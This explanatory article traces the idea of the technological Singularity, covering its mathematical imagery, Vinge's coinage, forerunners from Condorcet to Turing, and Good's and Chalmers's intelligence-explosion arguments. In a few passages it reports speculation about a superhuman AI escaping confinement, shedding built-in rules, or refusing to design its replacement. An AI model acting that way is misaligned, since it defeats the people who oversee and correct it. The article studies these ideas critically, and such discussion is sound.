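# The technological Singularity: origins, arguments, popular spread and the charge that it is a religion

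## What does "the Singularity" mean?

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which technology changes faster than people can understand or control, usually because minds smarter than human ones have taken over inventing it. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word this use in the 1980s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and he expects the event around 2045. Some believers hope it will end disease, ageing and perhaps death, while others fear human extinction. Many scientists and philosophers doubt that it will happen, and some of them regard the belief as a religion.

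*Superintelligence* means a mind that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes it as at least as far above the cleverest human as the cleverest human is above a mouse. Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that machines would become superintelligent within the first third of the 21st century.

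Superintelligence could also come from people raising their own intelligence with tools, networks or direct links between brain and computer. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called this route *intelligence amplification*. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, observed that stories about artificial minds usually end in danger to human existence, while stories about amplified people usually end in triumph, and that newspapers confuse the two.

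*Mind uploading* is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Philosophers have not settled whether the copy would be conscious or whether it would be the same person. *Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. Transhumanists have often believed in the Singularity too, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, treats that belief as part of what united the movement. Neither view requires the other, since a person can want longer lives without expecting a sudden break in history, or can expect the break and dread it.

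### The borrowed image

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value. The function y = 1/x has a singularity at x = 0, because division by zero is undefined. At every other x the value is finite, though it can be very large close to zero. When x is a thousandth, for example, y is a thousand.

Physicists use "singularity" for places where their equations give infinite values. In the theory of relativity, density and the curvature of space-time become infinite at the centre of a black hole. Some distance from the centre is the event horizon, a boundary from inside which not even light can escape, so an outside observer cannot see what happens within. The horizon is not itself a singularity. Kurzweil points out in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book, that it has a finite size and that the forces are finite anywhere one could measure them.

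Vinge compared the Singularity to a black hole mainly because neither can be seen into. In a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which contains the earliest use listed under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he predicted a change in human history as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. Strictly, it is a black hole's horizon that blocks the view, and later writers spoke of the Singularity's "event horizon". Vinge's 1993 essay adds that our models break down at the Singularity and "must be discarded", which is closer to how an equation breaks down at an infinity. Historians of the term disagree about its source. The Kurzweil Library's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) traces Vinge's word to mathematics, while Eden traces it to black holes, an account the *Omni* column supports.

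Kurzweil instead uses the term for the shape of a curve. The graph of 1/x climbs until it looks vertical as x approaches zero, and he expects a graph of technological progress to look like that by the middle of this century. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the function that grows this way is accordingly "the rate of progress itself". But Kurzweil does not think the rate ever becomes infinite, so his Singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he wrote that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", only growth so steep that unaided humans experience it as a break.

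The British statistician I. J. Good used a different image, an "intelligence explosion". His 1965 argument about machines that design better machines underlies much of the later debate.

### Three senses of the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory and dangers of AI, sorted these uses into three schools in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group then called the Singularity Institute. He separated each school's modest core claim from its strong one.

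In the *intelligence explosion* sense, the Singularity is a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that increases intelligence, and smarter minds then make still smarter ones. The strong claim compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it. Yudkowsky names Good and himself as advocates. Chalmers takes the feedback loop to be the core meaning of the word, whether or not anything goes to infinity. The more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from one that also needs better chip designs and one that needs automated chip production as well.

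The *event horizon* sense is Vinge's. It holds that all progress so far has come from human brains, so once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ from the present in kind, not just in having more gadgets. The strong claim is that nobody can know anything about that future, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being equally smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as it did.

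The *accelerating change* sense is mainly Kurzweil's. On this view, people tend to wrongly expect about as much change in the coming decades as in past ones. Each technology helps to build the next, so the pace of change increases. In the strong version, this acceleration follows smooth curves, so a careful forecaster can predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. The usual example is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, known as Moore's law after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016) judged that the law had held reasonably accurately since 1975.

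The core claims are broadly compatible. A person can believe that technology is speeding up, that it will produce minds smarter than ours, and that such minds will improve themselves and make the world very strange. But the strong claims tend to contradict one another, as Yudkowsky points out.

Kurzweil forecasts that by the end of this century, half a century after his date for the Singularity, the machine part of our minds will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided brain. He concedes that looking past the horizon is "difficult, although not impossible". His forecast is worthless if the strong form of Vinge's claim is right and nothing beyond the Singularity can be predicted. But the strong form seems too strong. A weak chess player facing Deep Blue cannot predict its next move but can predict with great confidence that it will win. Vinge himself describes an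 "opaque wall across the future", then offers specific guesses about what lies behind it, including minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves and communicate over channels far wider than speech.

Kurzweil's and Good's accounts also differ. Moore's law records how fast human engineers improved chips with the tools they had. If machines take over the engineering and think thousands of times faster, there is no obvious reason for the doubling time to stay at two years. Extending the old curve to 2099 assumes that superhuman designers would make no difference to the speed of design. Kurzweil answers that the curve already includes the machines. In his view, people would eventually be too slow to keep the acceleration going, and the shift to non-biological intelligence allows it to continue. This answer is consistent, but it needs a reason why machine designers would stay on the curve that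 human designers began.

The contrast is weaker if self-improvement starts slowly. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are the differences between a singularity*…, cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who considers an intelligence explosion very likely but still expects a gradual takeoff. Only a sudden jump conflicts with a smooth curve, and a feedback loop does not have to produce one.

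The same events could also fit one definition and not another. If medicine, energy and manufacturing advanced ever faster for fifty years, with no mind anywhere smarter than a human, that might well satisfy Kurzweil's 2005 definition, a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. But it would not satisfy Vinge, who called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

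Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. He agreed that most of them cluster around the same three, and credited Bostrom with noticing this in 1998. The others include a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells gave rise to many-celled animals; a crisis brought on by growing complexity; and the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. His list also includes literally infinite progress, which few if any people think plausible. He notes that Vinge's essay uses several of the meanings at once.

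Eden argued that every careful account of the Singularity shares three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Kurzweil's account fits awkwardly, because the only discontinuity he allows is one that unenhanced observers would perceive.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Much of the argument about the Singularity turns on curves, and people often say "exponential" when they mean only "very fast". The word has an exact meaning. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows in proportion to its own size, which gives it a constant doubling time. If it starts at 1 and doubles every two years, as under Moore's law, its size after t years is

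x(t) = 2^(t/2).

Growth is hyperbolic when the doubling time itself shrinks. In the simplest case the rate of growth is proportional to the square of the size, so that something ten times as large grows a hundred times as fast. An example that also starts at 1 is

x(t) = 40/(40 − t).

This quantity takes 20 years to double the first time, 10 years the second time, and half as long each time after that. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 years. At t = 40 the formula divides by zero, so the curve has a true mathematical singularity at that date.

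Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling K. The growth rate depends both on the size already reached and on the room left, K − x. For a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles about every two years, the formula is

x(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t/2)).

The table follows all three curves for 40 years, with K set at 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
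|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.3 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 2 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 4 | 970 |
| 39 | 741,455 | 40 | 999 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | no value | 999 |

A year before the end, the hyperbola has reached only 40, while the exponential is above 700,000. The hyperbola overtakes the exponential only in about the last 20 minutes, at a value of about a million. It is at 21 million one minute before the end and above a billion one second before. Nothing special happens to the exponential at year 40, and it goes on doubling every two years. The logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from the exponential for the first ten years, and an observer in year 10 who had only the data would struggle to tell which of the two it was.

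Kurzweil's curves are exponential. He adds that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially, but even this "double" exponential has a finite value at every date. One version of the machine argument does follow the hyperbolic pattern. Chalmers quotes an early essay by Yudkowsky that supposes computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, who are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the infinite series ends within four years. Chalmers then supposes that each new machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last, so that speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within the four years. He grants that this process would truly deserve the name "singularity", but says the laws of physics would cut it short.

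Whether intelligence grows exponentially also depends on the scale used to measure it. Walsh observes that exponential growth becomes a straight line if one measures intelligence by its logarithm. Unlike transistors, which can be counted, intelligence has no agreed unit, so calling its growth exponential assumes a particular scale.

A formula that reaches infinity can still be useful. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to the growth of world population and put the date of its singularity in their title, "Doomsday: Friday 13 November, A.D. 2026". The curve fitted past growth well, but Sandberg notes that population growth stopped following it around 1970. He compares such models with theories of gravity, in which an infinity marks where the theory stops applying. In his view, a singularity in a growth model suggests that something the model leaves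 out will take over before the predicted date, but the model can't be used to identify what that will be.

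## Where did the word and the idea come from?

The idea is much older than the word. From the 1790s on, writers argued that knowledge or machinery speeds up its own growth and that human life would change beyond recognition as a result. The first known use of "singularity" for such a change is in a 1958 obituary, and the word caught on only after Vinge took it up in the 1980s.

### Forerunners

Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary politician, opposed the execution of Louis XVI and had to go into hiding during the Terror. While hiding, he wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, which appeared after he died in prison in 1794. He argued that progress was accelerating because science improves education and better education advances science. He noted that an ordinary student finishing school in the 1790s could know more mathematics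 than Isaac Newton had, and he thought later generations could overtake earlier geniuses in the same way. He also predicted that the average human life would keep lengthening forever, and he hoped that education might eventually improve the human body and mind.

In *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, Prasad (2019) goes further and credits Condorcet with the first mathematical model of an intelligence explosion. The model is a theorem about voting from 1785, now called Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose that n people each judge whether a statement is true, that each is right with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as n grows. For an odd number of voters, that chance is the sum of

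C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With 101 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 58% of the time. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

So a small gain in individual knowledge can make a group far more reliable. Condorcet expected wiser majorities to lead to better schooling, which raises p, and better medicine, which raises n, and these would make majorities wiser still. Prasad calls the certainty at the end of this process "Condorcet's singularity".

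The comparison is strained. A probability can't exceed 1, so the curve flattens as it approaches that limit, whereas an intelligence explosion is supposed to steepen. The feedback comes from Condorcet's beliefs about how societies improve, not from the theorem. Voters who learn from the same teachers will tend to make the same mistakes, which violates the theorem's assumption that votes are independent. Condorcet saw part of this problem and wanted people to vote by post so that factions would not form in large meetings.

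The *Sketch* is better evidence that Condorcet anticipated the idea, because it combines acceleration, a feedback loop, very long lives and improved minds. But he expected progress to come from people and schools, without thinking machines, and he died before writing the larger work in which he had promised proofs. The economist Thomas Malthus wrote his 1798 *Essay on the Principle of Population* partly as a reply to the *Sketch*. Condorcet had already accepted that scarce resources might slow or stop population growth, though he thought knowledge could keep growing anyway.

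In "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams measured progress by coal. He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because each ton yielded three or four times as much power by 1900. At that pace, he wrote, Americans alive in 2000 would control unlimited power and think in "complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind". He later applied the law to thought. As Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*, he predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

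Adams got his dates from a rule in his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. The coal figures could not have given him that date, because a quantity that doubles every ten years never becomes infinite. Under his rule, each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. He took the mechanical phase to have run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The square root of 300 is about 17, so an electrical phase would end in 1917. The square root of 17 is about 4, so one last phase would bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two phases would take 20 years and about 4.5 years, and the end would come around 2025.

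This arithmetic depends on counting in years. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60, so in months the electrical phase lasts five years instead of 17. Nothing in history makes the year the right unit, so Adams's dates are worthless as forecasts, although real data supported his sense that change was speeding up.

In "The Last Evolution", a 1932 magazine story, the American science fiction writer John W. Campbell imagined people building minds that then built better ones, an idea that neither Condorcet nor Adams had. Alien invaders wipe out humanity, but humanity's thinking machines carry on the war and design successors more advanced than themselves. The last of these, a being of pure force, defeats the invaders. Campbell was not making a forecast, and he gave no reason to expect anything like this to happen.

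Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped found computer science, predicted in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He reasoned that machines would not die and could improve by learning and by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, and cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, whose people destroy their machines for fear of being ruled by them. In 1965, I. J. Good added the argument that machines would also redesign themselves.

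These writers had parts of the idea early, but there is little sign that Condorcet or Adams influenced the people who later spread it. Vinge thought that most people who reflect seriously on technical progress arrive at the idea independently, and he said he had "discovered" Good's paper.

### A conversation with von Neumann

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers, died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a tribute for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. He wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue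 as we know them.

Later writers often print this sentence as a quotation from von Neumann, but it is Ulam's paraphrase. In the sentence just before it, Ulam puts quotation marks around his friend's words about the fear that future societies might value abstract science less. He uses none here, writing only that "one conversation centered on" technology. He doesn't say when they spoke, what they thought would bring human affairs to such a point, or which of them chose the word "singularity". Von Neumann is a reasonable guess, but nobody can be sure.

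The sentence was already in the draft that Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study, on 30 December 1957. In their letters (Oppenheimer and Ulam 1958), Ulam explained that he had written in haste and asked what to omit or add, and Oppenheimer answered that he "would not change a word". Ulam revised some nearby passages before publication but left this one unchanged. He was evidently content with the wording, but that doesn't make it any more likely to be von Neumann's.

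Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term. It means a point near which a function behaves more erratically than 1/x does near zero. For example, e^(1/x) has an essential singularity at zero. When x is a hundredth, its value is about 3 followed by 43 zeros, but when x is minus a hundredth, it is almost exactly zero. If x may also be a complex number, the function comes as close as one likes to any value within any region around zero, however small. In this technical sense, the phrase would suggest a future that could go in any direction, which is closer to Vinge's later meaning than to a curve shooting upwards. But Ulam may have meant "essential" in its everyday sense, and a single phrase is too little evidence to tell.

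Vinge thought von Neumann had meant something different. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that von Neumann "is still thinking of normal progress", not of superhuman minds. He repeated this in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction excerpts. In his account, von Neumann expected technology to become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, whereas Vinge thought it would be unknowable because technology had created something smarter than people.

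Even this reads a little into the source, since Ulam wrote that human affairs could not *continue*, not that nobody could know what would replace them. But Vinge's main point is sound. Ulam mentions neither machines nor intelligence in that sentence, so it is odd to credit von Neumann with a theory of superintelligence based on it. In 2008 Vinge added that progress too fast for people to understand probably wouldn't happen without smarter-than-human minds.

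### The science fiction writer's problem

Vinge came to the subject through a difficulty in his own work. He wrote hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science, and he also liked stories about empires spread across the stars. He told Blaschke in *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, that these two tastes conflicted. An interstellar empire needs a great deal of technical progress, and long before people had made that much, they would probably have made minds greater than their own. The history of the empire would then be the history of those minds. Neither Vinge nor his readers could think like such beings, so he could not write honestly about what they would want or do.

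Vinge had already run into the problem in the 1960s. His story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer, appeared in 1966 in the magazine *Analog*, then edited by Campbell. A human author can still manage such a character, but a human with an amplified mind is much harder to write. Vinge later recalled that when he tried a story of that kind, Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

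By his own account, Vinge first used the word "singularity" for this barrier at the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. He was on a panel with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. In Lightspeed's 2012 interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling the audience that what followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". The word probably occurred to him while he was speaking, by analogy with a black hole, which lets out very few kinds of information. He thought the word was his only special contribution that day, since the ideas behind it went back at least to the 1950s.

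He liked to compare Mark Twain with a goldfish to explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from ordinary inventions. If a time machine brought Twain to the 21st century, he would understand the modern world within a day or two, however much it surprised him, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. People looking ahead to earlier technologies could have understood the changes, as Twain would, but a world with superhuman intelligence would be as far beyond them as the modern world is beyond a goldfish.

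The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Vinge met at the same conference, objected to the word at once, though he agreed with everything else. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled that Moravec thought the transition would seem smooth to anyone who took part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said. Vinge accepted that his own claim might turn out not to matter if people became smarter along the way. This limits the event horizon sense of the word, because whether the future is unintelligible depends on who is looking, and a person whose own mind was growing might never reach a point where they stopped understanding.

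Vinge first used the word in print in January 1983, in "First Word", the opinion column of *Omni*. He compared the singularity to a black hole and wrote that it "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

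Science fiction writers also found ways other than war to avoid describing superhuman minds directly. Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the intelligence of everyone on Earth rises sharply, tells part of its story through a character who started out with very little. *SF Encyclopedia* lists such viewpoints among the methods writers have used, along with those of animals and people immune to the change. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge later divided the galaxy into zones and made superhuman intelligence impossible in some of them, which he called a "magical assumption".

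In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge set the story after the event instead. In the novel, people can enclose themselves in a field where time stops and come out centuries or millions of years later without having aged. Some people are inside these fields when the rest of humanity disappears. They come out to an empty planet and never learn for certain what happened. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* compares this Earth to an "abandoned playground" that an evolving humanity has left behind. The plot is a murder mystery among the stragglers, set some 50 million years from now. Because these characters missed the Singularity, Vinge could write about people his readers would understand.

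In an afterword he wrote that a "clean vanishing of the human race" seemed very unlikely, so the empty Earth was not a forecast. *Analog* serialised the novel from May to August 1986, bringing the idea to readers who had never seen the column. *Murder in deep time* (2009), an essay on the website of the publisher Tor, calls the novel "the book that introduces the idea of the Singularity". That is a fair description of its place in science fiction, but the column appeared more than three years earlier.

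### Who coined "technological singularity"?

People who disagree about where the word and the idea came from are often answering different questions. Ulam's tribute contains the first known use of "singularity" for a break in human history, and Vinge was the first known to use it for a break caused by superhuman intelligence. The two-word phrase "technological singularity" is harder to date, as the wording of the early printed uses shows.

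| Year | Writer and place | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Ulam, tribute to von Neumann | "some essential singularity" |
| 1983 | Vinge, column in *Omni* | "a kind of singularity" |
| 1986 | Vinge, *Marooned in Realtime* | "the Singularity" |
| 1989 | Marc Stiegler, story in *Analog* | "Singularity" |
| 1993 | Vinge, essay for a NASA symposium | "The Coming Technological Singularity" |
| 1997 | Damien Broderick, *The Spike* | "a technological singularity, as it's been termed" |

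In the *Locus* interview, Vinge said he first used the full phrase "technological singularity" at the 1982 panel. But in the 2008 interview he mentioned only "singularity", and the dictionary's quotation from the 1983 column also has only that word. His recollections of the panel, from about twenty years later or more, agree on the year and the occasion, so he very probably used the word there, but they are weak evidence for his exact words. The dictionary's earliest dated quotation containing the full phrase is the 1997 passage by Broderick, an Australian writer. Broderick can't have coined it, since he reports it as an existing term and Vinge had used it in a title four years earlier.

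*The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) dates Vinge's first use of the phrase to 1988, citing a work of his from that year without quoting it. He published a story collection in 1988, so the phrase may have appeared in print then, but Vinge himself dated his first use to 1982. The safest answer is that Vinge coined the phrase, perhaps aloud in 1982 and in print by 1993 at the latest.

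Other conflicting dates are plain mistakes. *Technological singularity*, an entry from the reference database publisher EBSCO, dates von Neumann's use of the term to 1958, a year after his death, and Vinge's application of it to computers to 1993, ten years after the *Omni* column. The column's date is not in doubt. The dictionary cites page 10 of the January 1983 issue, and Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* reproduces a scan of the page. Vinge also lists the column under 1983 in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calling it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". Orban, the interviewer, placed the idea in the 1940s, but Ulam gave no date for his conversation with von Neumann.

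The meaning began to shift within a few years of the column. A character in Stiegler's 1989 story explains Singularity, which he credits to Vinge, as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up "will overwhelm us". This definition leaves out superhuman minds and is closer to what Ulam described than to what Vinge meant.

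## How does the argument from self-improving machines work?

If people built a machine that was better than they are at designing machines, it could design an even better one. That machine could do the same, and human intelligence would end up far behind. Good gave this argument its classic form in 1965. Vinge later argued that the process would start within decades and that nobody could prevent it, and Yudkowsky worked out how fast it might go. Critics have mostly disputed the pace, arguing that improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

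### Good's last invention

Good worked with Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. In a 1959 lecture at IBM he predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one, and he thought it might lead either to utopia or to human extermination. The version people still quote is a single paragraph in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about memory and meaning. The argument runs as follows.

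1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

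The proviso at the end is easy to miss, and Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before it, but it affects the conclusion a good deal. Nothing in the first four steps requires a docile machine, so the explosion could happen without one. The machine could then be people's last invention because they had lost control of it. Even if the machine were docile, people would depend on it to tell them how to control it.

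Good knew that an ultraintelligent machine could help or harm humanity. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain" because humanity might become redundant. He still opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

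The paragraph has gaps, although an article on Gizmodo calls it "a simple and elegant proof". One is that a machine could be a better designer than any human and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap by pointing out that people designed the first such machine. As a better designer than they were, it should be able to design something more intelligent than itself. This reply assumes that the machine has as much time, equipment and help as its makers had. Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, but a whole industry might have built it.

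Good also needed a reason to think that machines would get past the human level. Vivian Bowden, an early promoter of computers in Britain, had said on television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since there was an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for this. He also considered the worry that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement, as one does in a science fiction story he mentions, and answered that it could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

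Good predicted the technology more accurately than the timing. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural networks and to learn from experience, much as a child does. But he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build it in the 20th century.

### Vinge's case for an early date

Vinge's 1993 essay names four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that was "awake" and smarter than people. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" together. People and computers might become so closely connected that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since any one of them would be enough. However, all except the biological route rely on better computer hardware, so they are not fully independent.

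He also based his forecast on hardware. It had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and he extended the curve to predict superhuman intelligence within thirty years. This required an estimate of how much computing a brain does, and experts disagreed enormously. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others thought that single neurons might do far more than most people supposed, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, computers would make up a factor of a thousand in 20 years, by about 2012, and a factor of ten billion in 66 years, by about 2058.

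Powerful hardware would also need the right software. Vinge expected many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only when hardware was much more powerful than the brain. In 2010, Chalmers considered software the main obstacle and thought hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He would have been surprised to see it by 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. So one can accept the argument for an explosion and still reject Vinge's timetable.

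Vinge used a comparison with evolution to argue that the change would be fast. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests solutions in the real world. People can test solutions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that machines running such simulations much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. He imagined that the world might be unrecognizable a month or two after the first superhuman mind appeared, or even a day or two after.

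The comparison gives a good reason to expect faster progress, but little reason to expect it within days. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that human progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, although brains had not become faster. Language, trade and larger populations must have made much of the difference, and speed alone would not give a mind equivalents of these.

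Vinge distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a mind like ours that runs much faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a better kind of mind, as different from ours as ours is from a dog's. He asked whether a dog that thought at enormous speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight, and evidently doubted it. He complained that many speculations about superintelligence describe only the fast kind.

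Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a machine mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted researchers to enter teams of people and computers in chess tournaments and to study computer networks as tools for thinking together. He had also hoped to show that amplification was safer, but admitted that he could not. Amplified individuals might become a "sinister elite" with the deadly competitiveness they inherited through evolution, which a machine mind might lack.

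Vernor Vinge could imagine worse outcomes than human extinction. He also feared that superhuman systems would use human-level minds as components. Some of those minds might do nothing except process signals, and others might be so single-minded that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital.

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would become self-aware. It would be a golden age, but also the end of progress. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge suggested that software might be the limit instead. He proposed, half in jest, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware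 power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would bring only linear progress in what they could do.

He proposed watching how people built their largest systems to tell which way things were going. If they kept engineering software line by line, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology, the Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in animal terms. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which engineers train on data and only partly understand, so his forecast was right about the method, though this does not show that he was right about the runaway.

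### Could anyone stop it?

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that bans the work only ensures that someone else makes the advance first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

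He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind locked up, as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. For every minute the masters experienced, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan an escape. He thought building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the version without them.

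Fisher and Severini observe that the appeal to competition was new in 1993 and that it concerns human society, not technology. They think it should be listed with the feedback loops in intelligence and speed, as a "competition explosion". They also argue that believing in it creates pressure to be first. A government that is sure its rivals will build superintelligence has a reason to start its own programme, which gives the rivals a reason to speed up theirs. Such a race would seem to confirm Vinge's prediction, even though the prediction had helped to start it.

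Vinge also assumes that each country decides on a ban alone, but countries can agree to hold back together if they can check on one another. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons is a mixed precedent, since most members complied but the Soviet Union secretly kept making the weapons. Chalmers lists deliberate prevention, along with disasters and lack of interest, among the things that could stop an explosion.

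By 1998 Vinge saw some of the danger in his own claim. He described two states that each believe the first to build a superhuman mind will win forever, and that take growing risks as the race nears its end, which he thought could lead to extinction. He also warned that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true, and he noticed how strongly this combination appealed to him.

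### What the argument has to assume

Chalmers restated the argument so that an opponent has to say which part fails. Leaving aside disasters and deliberate prevention, his version is:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human within centuries.
2. Once there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades.
3. Once there is AI more intelligent than any human, superintelligence will follow within decades.
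4. Therefore there will be superintelligence, within a few centuries or so.

Chalmers bases his case for human-level AI on the brain and evolution. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. A critic can answer that evolution needed an enormous amount of time or luck, and Chalmers grants that this is possible.

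The premise that AI will go beyond human level depends on how people reach that level. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no smarter. But a learning algorithm can usually be improved or given more to learn from. The leading AI systems of 2026 came from learning algorithms, which favours this premise.

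The last step rests on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It would fail if intelligence had a ceiling not far above ours, if being more intelligent did not make a machine a better designer, or if returns diminished. Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which one generation improves by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on. Improvements then never stop, but intelligence never gets more than about 21% above where it started.

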